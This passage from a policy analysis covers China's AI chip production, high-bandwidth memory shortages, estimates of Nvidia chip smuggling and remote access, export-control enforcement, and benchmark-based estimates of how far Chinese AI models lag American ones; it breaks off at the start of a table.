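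Epoch AI thinks Huawei reduced the two processor dies in each Ascend chip from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to 400 in the 950 to improve yield. By the formula, which starts from an assumed 70 percent, yield would rise from about 18 to 35 percent. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so each wafer would produce over three times as many working dies, though each die would do less computation. A press report reposted on SemiWiki, a chip industry forum, put SMIC's yield for 5 nm chips at around 30 percent and its prices 50 percent above TSMC's.

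SMIC's best mass-production process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage until at least 2030, because China's own extreme ultraviolet machines probably won't be ready before then. CSIS relays reports that a laboratory in Shenzhen has already built one, using former ASML engineers and parts from old machines. The Gillis' account of tacit knowledge suggests that such a machine may take a long time to run reliably in a factory.

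SMIC may still be able to make more processors than Huawei can use. According to Nikkei's sources, cited in TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), China produced fewer than 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nm or better in February 2026 and aimed for 100,000 within one to two years. A standard wafer holds about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres. At a 35 percent yield, about 50 work, enough for 25 Ascend 950s. If 10,000 wafers a month went to Huawei's AI chips, a year's supply would be

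10,000 × 12 × 25 = 3 million processors

That is twice Huawei's estimated output for 2026. With half the yield it would be 1.5 million, so the conclusion depends on the yield, which outsiders don't know.

### High-bandwidth memory as the binding constraint

A processor needs memory beside it in the same package, and a shortage of either part stops production:

finished chips = the smaller of (working dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

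Huawei's Ascend 910C chip uses two dies and eight 16-gigabyte stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million of these stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, before the United States restricted HBM in December 2024. According to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Huawei also obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. Those dies are enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs. Epoch AI expects both stockpiles to run out in 2026.

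SMIC can replace the dies, but no Chinese company can yet replace the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in large quantities. China's main hope is CXMT, its largest memory maker. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's wafers for HBM to rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month in 2028. TrendForce cites a report that CXMT has begun making HBM3E, a fairly recent generation, on a small scale and plans a large expansion in 2027. But in late November 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet. Epoch AI expects 240,000 of Huawei's chips to contain Chinese HBM. Without those chips, Huawei's output for the year would fall to about 760,000 H100 equivalents.

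Huawei's behaviour is further evidence of an HBM shortage. In early December it asked potential customers for its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, to find their own HBM, according to *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026). In February, its researchers are also due to present a custom memory design with a data connection twice as wide as that of HBM4, the newest standard.

Huawei's 950PR, which makes up half of the company's expected output in 2026, already avoids part of the problem. Epoch AI believes this chip uses a cheaper type of memory that CXMT can supply in quantity. The memory moves 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 in the 950DT. The chip is therefore better at processing a user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation, than at writing the answer, which requires rereading the model's weights repeatedly.

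SemiAnalysis did not foresee how much a design that needs less HBM would help Huawei. In September 2025 it forecast that the HBM shortage would cut Ascend production to about 300,000 chips in 2026 unless smuggling or CXMT filled the gap. Huawei shipped 572,000 in the first half of 2026. A control on one component limits output only until engineers find a design that needs less of it, although in this case the substitute made the chip less useful.

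Epoch AI expects memory to hold Huawei back for years. If Chinese high-bandwidth memory were the only memory Huawei could use, its output would stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. By then the memory shortage should be less severe, and Huawei's weaker chips would account for more of the gap. Even if Chinese memory production grows very fast, Epoch AI roughly estimates that Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, at most 18 percent of what it expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

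### How analysts make these estimates

Outsiders have to infer most figures on China's chip production. The standard method, used in TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question*, multiplies a foundry's wafer capacity by the number of working dies per wafer and the speed of each chip, so errors in these estimates multiply too. 3DTested compared two forecasts from 2025. Under SemiAnalysis's assumptions, Huawei could get over 5 million dies from SMIC in the last quarter of 2026 if half of SMIC's advanced output went to Ascend chips. JP Morgan expected Chinese factories to supply only 800,000 to 850,000 large dies in all of 2026.

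Analysts also define advanced capacity differently. Nikkei's figure of under 20,000 wafers a month covers 7 nm and 5 nm chips. The investment bank UBS estimated 30,000 to 50,000 for 2025, but Tom's Hardware points out that this includes processes as old as 28 nm, which is too outdated for a leading AI chip.

Teardowns, in which engineers open a chip and examine its parts, give firmer evidence of who made it. One found TSMC dies and Korean memory inside Huawei's 910C. According to The Decoder, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis projected 805,000. Foreign dies may help explain the gap, because SemiAnalysis's figure includes chips that contain them and Lutnick's may not.

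Epoch AI estimated how much HBM was smuggled by dividing unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative.

Epoch AI notes that its total of 1.5 million Ascends matches the number the Wall Street Journal reports Huawei expects to ship. But half of that total comes from a reported Huawei plan to ship 750,000 950PRs, so the two figures are not fully independent and their agreement can be misleading. To reach 1.5 million, Huawei would have to ship about 60 percent more chips in the second half of 2026 than in the first.

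### The domestic share of China's market

Estimates of Chinese chips' share of China's AI chip market in 2026 range from about half to nearly 90 percent. TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, first projected 50 percent, according to CSIS. In August, TrendForce (2026) forecast that Chinese chips would take nearly 90 percent of the high-end market because H200 shipments to China remained highly uncertain. The research firm IDC put Nvidia's share of shipments in the first half of the year at 34 percent and Huawei's at 28 percent, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). The Chinese designers named in the article had a combined 47 percent, and including smaller ones would raise the total.

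The estimates probably differ in which Nvidia chips they include. The Tom's Hardware article *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that Nvidia officially shipped no new AI chips to Chinese customers in the first half of 2026, yet IDC counted 678,000. Some of these may have reached China unofficially.

China's domestic share can also rise because imports fall. By IDC's count, Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips than in the first half of 2025, while Huawei shipped at most 270,000 more. If imports stopped, the domestic share would reach 100 percent even if Chinese factories made no additional chips.

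Shares of chip shipments are a poor guide to shares of compute. IDC did not specify which Nvidia models it counted, according to *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Measured by 8-bit speed, Nvidia's 678,000 chips would equal about 100,000 H100s if they were all H20s, or about 1.6 million if they were all B300s. Huawei's 572,000 chips equal roughly 340,000 H100s, assuming the average speed of its 2026 production. Nvidia's shipments could therefore provide anywhere from about a third of the compute of Huawei's to nearly five times as much.

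### Whether the controls accelerated self-sufficiency

China's government began its most ambitious chip programme in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip controls, and CSIS cites an estimate of $150 billion in public funding since then. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the US think tank FDD, argues on this basis that China's drive for self-reliance is not a response to American policy. The programme aimed for Chinese chips to meet 70 percent of domestic demand by 2025, but they met only about 30 percent.

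The clearest change after 2022 was a shift in Chinese demand toward domestic suppliers. Officials had pressed Chinese companies for decades to buy domestic chips and equipment, but most preferred better foreign products. The controls gave them a commercial reason to switch, because they might lose access to a foreign supplier at any time. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from about 10 to 15 percent before the controls tightened to 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025. American toolmakers told CSIS that Chinese factories were deliberately designing American tools out of their production lines.

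The strongest argument that the controls backfired is that they led Chinese chipmakers to buy tools from domestic suppliers. A new supplier needs customers to find faults and pay for the next version, and subsidies can fund a factory but can't make customers use its products. CSIS concludes that the controls may be achieving what decades of industrial policy could not. The evidence is stronger for ordinary chips than for AI chips, because CSIS thinks the toolmakers' gains probably came mostly from factories using older processes.

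Government procurement has since reinforced the change in demand. In 2024, officials reportedly told telecom operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. Tom's Hardware has reported a draft $295 billion plan for a national grid of data centres, under which Chinese companies would supply 80 percent of the chips.

In *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the historian Chris Miller argues that controls on chipmaking equipment badly slowed China's chip production, while controls on chips achieved less because Chinese developers still produced highly competitive models. Miller argues that if SMIC had received extreme ultraviolet machines from 2019, it would probably have bought many more and become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. CXMT would also have had a better chance of making good high-bandwidth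 memory. Miller adds that the equipment controls kept Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia, since SMIC could not make enough chips to replace it.

Miller's argument requires only that SMIC would have made more and better chips with extreme ultraviolet machines than without them. SMIC's low transistor density and its dependence on multipatterning are good evidence for this, although nobody can verify what it would have done with the machines. Owning them does not guarantee success, since Intel and Samsung both have them and still trail TSMC.

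Export controls on chips bring Chinese chipmakers customers, while controls on equipment and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limit how much they can make. As long as HBM is scarce, extra demand mostly raises prices. The price of Huawei's Ascend 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000, according to TrendForce. Higher prices can pay for expansion, so chip controls may still speed up Chinese production later. For now, selling China more Nvidia chips would probably not reduce Huawei's output much, because Huawei can sell nearly everything it makes.

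Supporters of chip sales argue that selling to China would keep its developers dependent on Nvidia's software, a position that the Asia Society describes and disputes. Washington tested the idea when it allowed H200 exports in January 2026. Beijing told companies not to buy the chips unless necessary, and Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* cites Lutnick as saying that Nvidia had not sold any by late April. The episode shows that lifting a control may not bring back earlier demand. It does not settle whether years of restrictions taught Beijing not to rely on American suppliers, as critics of the controls can argue, or whether Beijing will pursue self-sufficiency whatever Washington sells, as supporters of the controls can argue.

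The equipment controls have gaps as well. Huawei plans to make up for the low density of SMIC's chips by stacking one layer of processor circuits on another, and most of the machines that bond the layers need no export licence. Besi, a leading Dutch maker of these machines, earned about 27 percent of its revenue in China in the first half of 2025 and 45 percent by the fourth quarter. The White House said in July 2025 that it would strengthen controls on chipmaking equipment, but Feith, in a paper for the Hudson Institute, writes that it has not yet done so. Huawei, however, does not expect to use stacking in an Ascend chip until 2030. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, only about 1 percent of two-layer stacks of the largest dies would work.

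## Evidence on how Nvidia chips reach Chinese companies

Chinese factories cannot yet make enough good AI chips, so Chinese developers still rely heavily on Nvidia's. Some buy chips that US rules or a licence allow, and some have subsidiaries that buy them outside China. Others rent remote access to chips in foreign data centres, or use chips smuggled into China. Company accounts give fairly good figures for legal sales. For the other routes, analysts work from indictments, press investigations and customs records, and their estimates differ several-fold.

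### Licensed sales

Chinese customers have legally bought foreign AI chips equal to about 460,000 H100s since 2020, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* Almost all came from Nvidia. The purchases include about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100s because the conversion is based on processing speed. ChinaTalk says the H20's memory arguably makes it better than the H100 at running a finished model, so the total understates what these chips can do.

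Licensed sales of the H200 have added little so far. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. That was about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion Nvidia earned from data centres that quarter. On 17 November the company announced that it had stopped these shipments, although it still had US approval. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia also left Chinese data centres out of its sales forecast for the next quarter.

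China's government has limited these imports too. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling, notes that Beijing restricted the H20 after Washington allowed it again in July 2025. Beijing has also approved only some H200s. Crawford's *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (2026) cites a Reuters report that several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Those chips had already reached China under US export law, which, as Morrison Foerster point out, treats Hong Kong as part of China.

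Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under the new policy. If Nvidia's $2.4 billion paid for 40,000 chips, each cost $60,000, which is more than a Chinese buyer reportedly paid per H100 on the black market in 2024. Nvidia has therefore probably sold more H200s than have reached the mainland. But if the Hong Kong figure of 600,000 chips is right, the same $2.4 billion would cover them only at $4,000 each, so most of that stock must belong in other quarters' accounts or not be in Nvidia's revenue yet.

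### Chips in data centres abroad

A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needs a US licence for the same chips as its parent, so the rules leave few ways to obtain them through foreign subsidiaries. One exception is that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, according to *No Red Flags*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026).

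ChinaTalk gives no separate figure for subsidiaries' purchases. It counts the data centres that Chinese companies have built abroad together with the chips they rent, and the two can be hard to tell apart. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought Nvidia servers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald cites reports that Alibaba also lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, which would give Alibaba enough control over Megaspeed to come close to owning the chips.

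ChinaTalk estimates that both routes together account for about 1,026,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It assigned a range to each known cluster, then added a multiplier for unreported ones. The largest uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would say. The US government may not have known either. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the government was still mapping how Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips overseas.

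Many of the rented chips are newer and faster than anything China can buy legally. In a training run, chips exchange most of their data with others in the same building, so their distance from the customer matters little. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use the rented chips for large training runs, citing the delay in sending data over long distances, but this seems too pessimistic. Chinese rules on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

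### Estimates of smuggling

The most cautious method is to count only documented cases. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data. It found 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. These figures are well supported but tiny, and C4ADS considers them almost certainly too low.

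Other researchers extrapolate from known cases. The best-known estimate is in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, published by the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank. They modelled small resellers that re-export chips through shell companies, and front companies that pose as cloud providers and order in bulk. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain input to produce a range of results. The median was 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips made up about 10 percent of the training compute that China acquired that year, but the share could have been from 1 to 40 percent.

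Grunewald and Fist also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Based on the stock sellers claimed to have, the total would be about 100,000 H100s. Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can advertise chips they don't have.

Epoch AI estimates smuggling twice, once from chips leaving legitimate supply chains and once from sales inside China. For the first, it collected allegations from indictments and the press that cover about 157,000 chips, equal to 282,000 H100s. Some of these chips may never have reached China, and other smuggling has gone undetected. In simplified form, the calculation is

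smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

If half of the 282,000 H100 equivalents allegedly smuggled reached China, and investigators have detected a quarter of all smuggling, the total is 564,000, close to Epoch AI's median of 530,000. The total falls to 176,000 if investigators have detected 80 percent of smuggling and rises to 1.4 million if they have detected 10 percent. Epoch AI considers any detection rate in that range plausible. It bases its central guess of 25 percent partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, though nobody knows how closely those crimes resemble chip smuggling.

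The second estimate multiplies the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 vendors, each generally selling between 204 and 12,000 chips per year. It also assumes vendors handle about 82 percent of the trade. With values near the middle of these ranges, 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 chips, bringing the whole trade to about 146,000. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100 equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI combines this with the first estimate to arrive at 660,000.

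| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100 equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| SemiAnalysis | Through late 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts of chips | None given |

The first three estimates agree partly because they share inputs. ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 and built its 2025 figure with a similar model, while Epoch AI took its ranges for Chinese vendors from CNAS. The estimates also depend on a few large cases. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for almost 90 percent of the alleged compute in Epoch AI's list. When news of the Super Micro indictment broke, ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100 equivalents.

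SemiAnalysis instead compares the chips that leave factories with those it can find in data centres outside China. It estimates that the missing chips would draw 1.5 gigawatts of electrical power. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this into up to 1.5 million chips, or one kilowatt per chip. If each chip needs two kilowatts once servers and cooling are included, the number falls to 750,000. The method can detect smuggling that no journalist or prosecutor has noticed, but it also counts chips in a warehouse or an unreported data centre as missing. Most of the underlying data are private, so outsiders cannot check how large that error is.

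### What trade statistics show

Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis also report that, in public customs data, China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. Much of a gap like this can arise without smuggling, because China records imports by the country where they were made, while Taiwan records exports by the country it ships them to.

Suppose a Taiwanese factory sells an ordinary office server to a distributor in Malaysia, which resells it to a bank in Shanghai. Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, and China records an import from Taiwan. The gap between the two countries' records of their trade grows by the price of the server, although nobody has broken a law. The customs category includes ordinary servers as well as AI servers, so legal sales like this one can add to the gap.

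To distinguish AI servers from ordinary ones, Nanos and colleagues look at prices. Shipments linked to Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, far more than an ordinary server costs. In one smuggling case, a Chinese customer ordered servers with 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 per chip. At that price an eight-chip server would cost $400,000, which supports their reading. But a few very expensive racks would raise the average even if most units were ordinary servers, so the prices are better evidence that many AI servers reached China than of how many did.

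Nanos and colleagues estimate the value visible in public trade statistics at about $11 billion or more for 2026. At $50,000 per chip, that would buy 220,000 chips, which would draw less than half a gigawatt even at two kilowatts each. The public data therefore account for less than a third of SemiAnalysis's 1.5-gigawatt figure. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source of the rest is re-export from the United States.

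The trade figures for Malaysia alone are also suggestive of smuggling. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. China's practice of recording imports by country of origin explains this gap less easily. A Taiwanese server that passed through Malaysia should appear in China's data as Taiwanese, which would lower China's figure for imports from Malaysia. But servers assembled in Malaysia and sold through a third country would raise that figure, and some of those sales would be legal.

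False customs declarations would produce the same pattern, and Malaysian officials have found some. In June 2026 they seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport that were worth S$16.7 million and had been declared as computer components (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). In October they intercepted another falsely described shipment, worth US$12.2 million (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). Together the seizures were worth about US$25 million, roughly a quarter of one percent of SemiAnalysis's $11 billion.

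A rise in shipments to a transit country is much weaker evidence. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, 366 percent more than a year earlier. But Malaysia was building data centres at the time, and buyers were hurrying to get chips before the AI Diffusion Rule took effect.

### Megaspeed

Between 2023 and November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion. That is more than three times the number of H200s that Grunewald estimates mainland China has received under licence. C4ADS found that Megaspeed's ultimate ownership is complicated and that some of its owners may have ties to China.

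In October 2025, an Nvidia spokesman said that the company's employees had visited Megaspeed and "found no evidence of diversion" (The New York Times, *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*). Late that year, at the US government's request, Nvidia audited Megaspeed more thoroughly. It found about 86,000 of the chips but could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

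Nvidia later said it had visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. It has not said how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and the US Justice Department has taken over the investigation.

The missing chips may have been in storage, which is common when a company buys hardware faster than it can build data centres. They may also have gone to China, in which case the second count was wrong or included other chips. An independent check of serial numbers could probably settle the question. Until someone publishes one, the 50,000 chips are an unexplained gap in an audit, not a confirmed case of smuggling. Epoch AI treats them this way in its model, where the number that reached China ranges from zero upward.

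*Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips* (Moon, 2026) also describes evidence of a smuggling network linked to a former Megaspeed executive. Grunewald cites a report that the same executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 restricted chips into China. That number comes from two people who know the executive, and it is unclear how many of the chips passed through Megaspeed.

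### The Super Micro prosecution

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected to Super Micro Computer, a large American server maker, with conspiring to send servers worth $2.5 billion to Chinese customers in 2024 and 2025. One of the three is a founder of the company. The indictment does not name Super Micro itself (FDD, 2026).

According to the indictment, most of the servers went to a company in Southeast Asia that had no capacity to use them, and brokers then sent them on to China. Grunewald, citing press reports, identifies the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok firm. Running $2.5 billion of servers would take more than 100 megawatts, and all of Thailand's data centres together have only a few hundred megawatts. Anyone who compared the order with the buyer's power supply would have had reason to question it.

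Even in this case, the quantities are uncertain. Epoch AI interprets the indictment to mean that prosecutors allege $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025, while FDD gives $150 million for the same two months. In its model, Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers reached China. A court must also decide whether the defendants are guilty. But an indictment is stronger evidence than a news report with anonymous sources, because prosecutors commit to specific facts that they expect to prove.

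Other cases suggest that Nvidia's official approval of a company does not guarantee that it won't smuggle chips. In Singapore, prosecutors accuse the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region, of running a smuggling operation. The executive has pleaded not guilty. Chinese financing documents also indicate that Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents restricted Nvidia servers inside China, although the company disputes the documents.

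### The testimony of December 2026

Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about these cases in early December. Huang had said for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling to China. In a written statement to House committees on 1 December, he made a narrower claim: "Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge." Curi (2026) reports in *Willful blindness* that a senior House Republican said Huang had "recanted" his earlier position.

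In almost 12 hours of testimony, Huang answered many questions with "I do not recall" or "I don't know", according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*. The committees also asked about his undisclosed relationship with the former Megaspeed executive. The relationship matters because Nvidia itself audited Megaspeed, and a company whose chief executive has a personal tie to a customer is a poor choice to audit that customer.

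The Senate Banking Committee held a public hearing two days later. Its chairman, Tim Scott, announced a demand that Nvidia preserve all records on the matter (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those records could reveal more than the testimony did, especially if they include Nvidia's second count of Megaspeed's chips.

### China's total and the US total

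ChinaTalk adds up the routes as follows. The first row leaves out the H200s sold in 2026, and the last two rows include compute that is not from Nvidia or not in China.

| Source of compute | H100 equivalents | 90 percent range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
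| Chips abroad, rented or in Chinese companies' own clusters | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100% |

By these figures, smuggled chips and chips abroad provide 52 percent of China's compute. Grunewald more recently estimated that smuggled and remotely accessed chips "probably make up almost half". The two estimates are consistent, given how uncertain each part is.

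A second ChinaTalk analyst independently estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its models, and also arrived at the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s. According to an official Chinese speech, the country had 1.59 million petaflops of AI compute at the end of 2025, where a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. If officials used 16-bit speeds, that equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China. If they used 8-bit speeds, it equals half as many.

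ChinaTalk compares China's total with Epoch AI's worldwide estimate of 20 million H100 equivalents, which gives China about 14 percent. There is no equally careful figure for the United States. If Americans had access to all the rest, they would have 17.2 million, about six times as much as China. The real ratio is lower because other countries own some of those chips. The upper limit ranges from about three to ten times across ChinaTalk's range of estimates for China.

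The lag formula from the theory of compute gaps shows how much the leaks matter. With effective compute growing twelvefold a year, a sixfold gap equals a lag of just under nine months. If Americans had used all the smuggled chips and chips abroad that were available to Chinese companies, the ratio would be about 14 to one and the lag almost 13 months. Smuggling and remote access would then have shortened the US lead by about four months. This estimate is rough because what a developer can train depends on how much compute it can gather in one place, not on its country's total.

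### What enforcement can detect

The Bureau of Industry and Security has few resources for finding smuggled chips. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while the bureau had $55 million a year to enforce all US export controls. In 2025 the White House asked Congress to raise the bureau's total budget from $191 million to $313 million.

An audit can show that chips are missing, as the first one at Megaspeed did. But it shows where the hardware is on only one day, and the owner may move it the next. It also depends on inspectors looking closely. In one US case, the defendants allegedly set out dummy servers in a warehouse, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*.

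The Chip Security Act, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved, would require AI chips to verify their location. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says this requires no hardware changes and no remote shutdown mechanism. A server at a known location can send a chip a coded message and time the response. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip from a server in Singapore takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China.

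Location checks would have helped a great deal with Megaspeed. Chips in a warehouse are often switched off and could not have responded, but the owner could have turned them on to prove where they were. A chip that never responds might be broken, in storage or in China, so a missing response only shows investigators which chips to look into. The checks would also do little about chips that smugglers have already delivered, whose users have no reason to install new software. And they cannot detect remote access, because the rented chips are in a permitted location.

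The November 2026 rule covers some of what location checks miss. It requires chip sellers and data centres to investigate who owns their customers, which could reveal that a company registered in Singapore has a Chinese parent. It also requires a licence for exports to five high-risk countries, which lets officials question a large order before the chips leave. If the rule had been in force in 2024, sending $2.5 billion of servers to Thailand would have required a licence application. But the rule relies on documents, and a company willing to set up a front can also invent customers. The rule works best when officials can compare the paperwork with something physical, such as a site's electricity supply.

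### Early effects of the November rule

Nanos and colleagues cite a report that Nvidia responded to the rule, which covers four Southeast Asian countries, by telling its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers there. Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers in those countries that they cannot deliver servers already on order. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. The halt has also affected companies that are not Chinese, much as earlier Entity List additions led American suppliers to give up lawful Chinese customers.

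Banks have put loans for related projects on hold, but they started doing so before the rule. On 13 November, six days before it took effect, Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that about half of the financing deals for planned data centres in Malaysia had stalled. The smuggling investigations and the expectation of new controls had already frightened lenders, so the rule is only partly responsible for the stalled loans.

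Nobody has yet measured how much compute Chinese companies have lost. Existing arrangements can continue without a licence until mid-February 2027, and chips already in use can keep running even if deliveries stop. If operators sell the chips that Chinese customers had been renting, who buys them will matter as much as the sales, because second-hand chips can also end up in China.

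## What AI models show about the US-China gap

American developers have up to about six times as much compute as Chinese ones, but the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. The frontier lag is how long Chinese models take to reach a level of ability after US models first reach it. Estimates from 2026 range from about one to eight months. They differ mainly because researchers test different abilities and convert scores into months in different ways.

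### How researchers measure the lag

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks such as exam questions or programming problems. A raw score depends on how hard the tasks are, so more careful studies use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, treats AI models as the students:

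probability that model *i* solves task *j* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI converts ability into points, and each lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In April 2026 it gave DeepSeek's V4 Pro about 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260. A lead of 460 points multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 percent of the time.

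To convert a gap in scores into months, researchers check when American models first reached the Chinese model's score. V4 Pro did about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, so CAISI put the lag at eight months. Epoch AI uses a similar method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. By this measure, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

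These are backward-looking lags. A forward-looking lag is the time China will need to match the best current American model, and it can be much longer. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) estimated in July that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind looking backward. But scaling01 also estimated that Moonshot and its competitor Zhipu (also called Z.ai) would each need almost nine months to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. Mythos Preview did not affect the backward-looking figure, which depends only on when the US passed Kimi K3's level.

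### Estimates for 2026

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that Zhipu's June model was similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. This lag is shorter than V4 Pro's, but the GLM-5.2 evaluation did not test abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weak areas, so the two lags are not quite comparable.

Chinese models are closer in cybersecurity. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared GLM-5.2's performance on narrow cyber tasks to that of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released about four months earlier. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that AISI found the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind in this field, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap was somewhat longer on extended simulated attacks.

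In the shortest estimate, scaling01 put Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. The estimate uses the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models by a weighted average of benchmark scores. Short programming problems and agent tasks, in which a model works through several steps with software tools, make up 58 percent of the index, so it is a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general ability.

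| Source of the estimate | What it measures | Models tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
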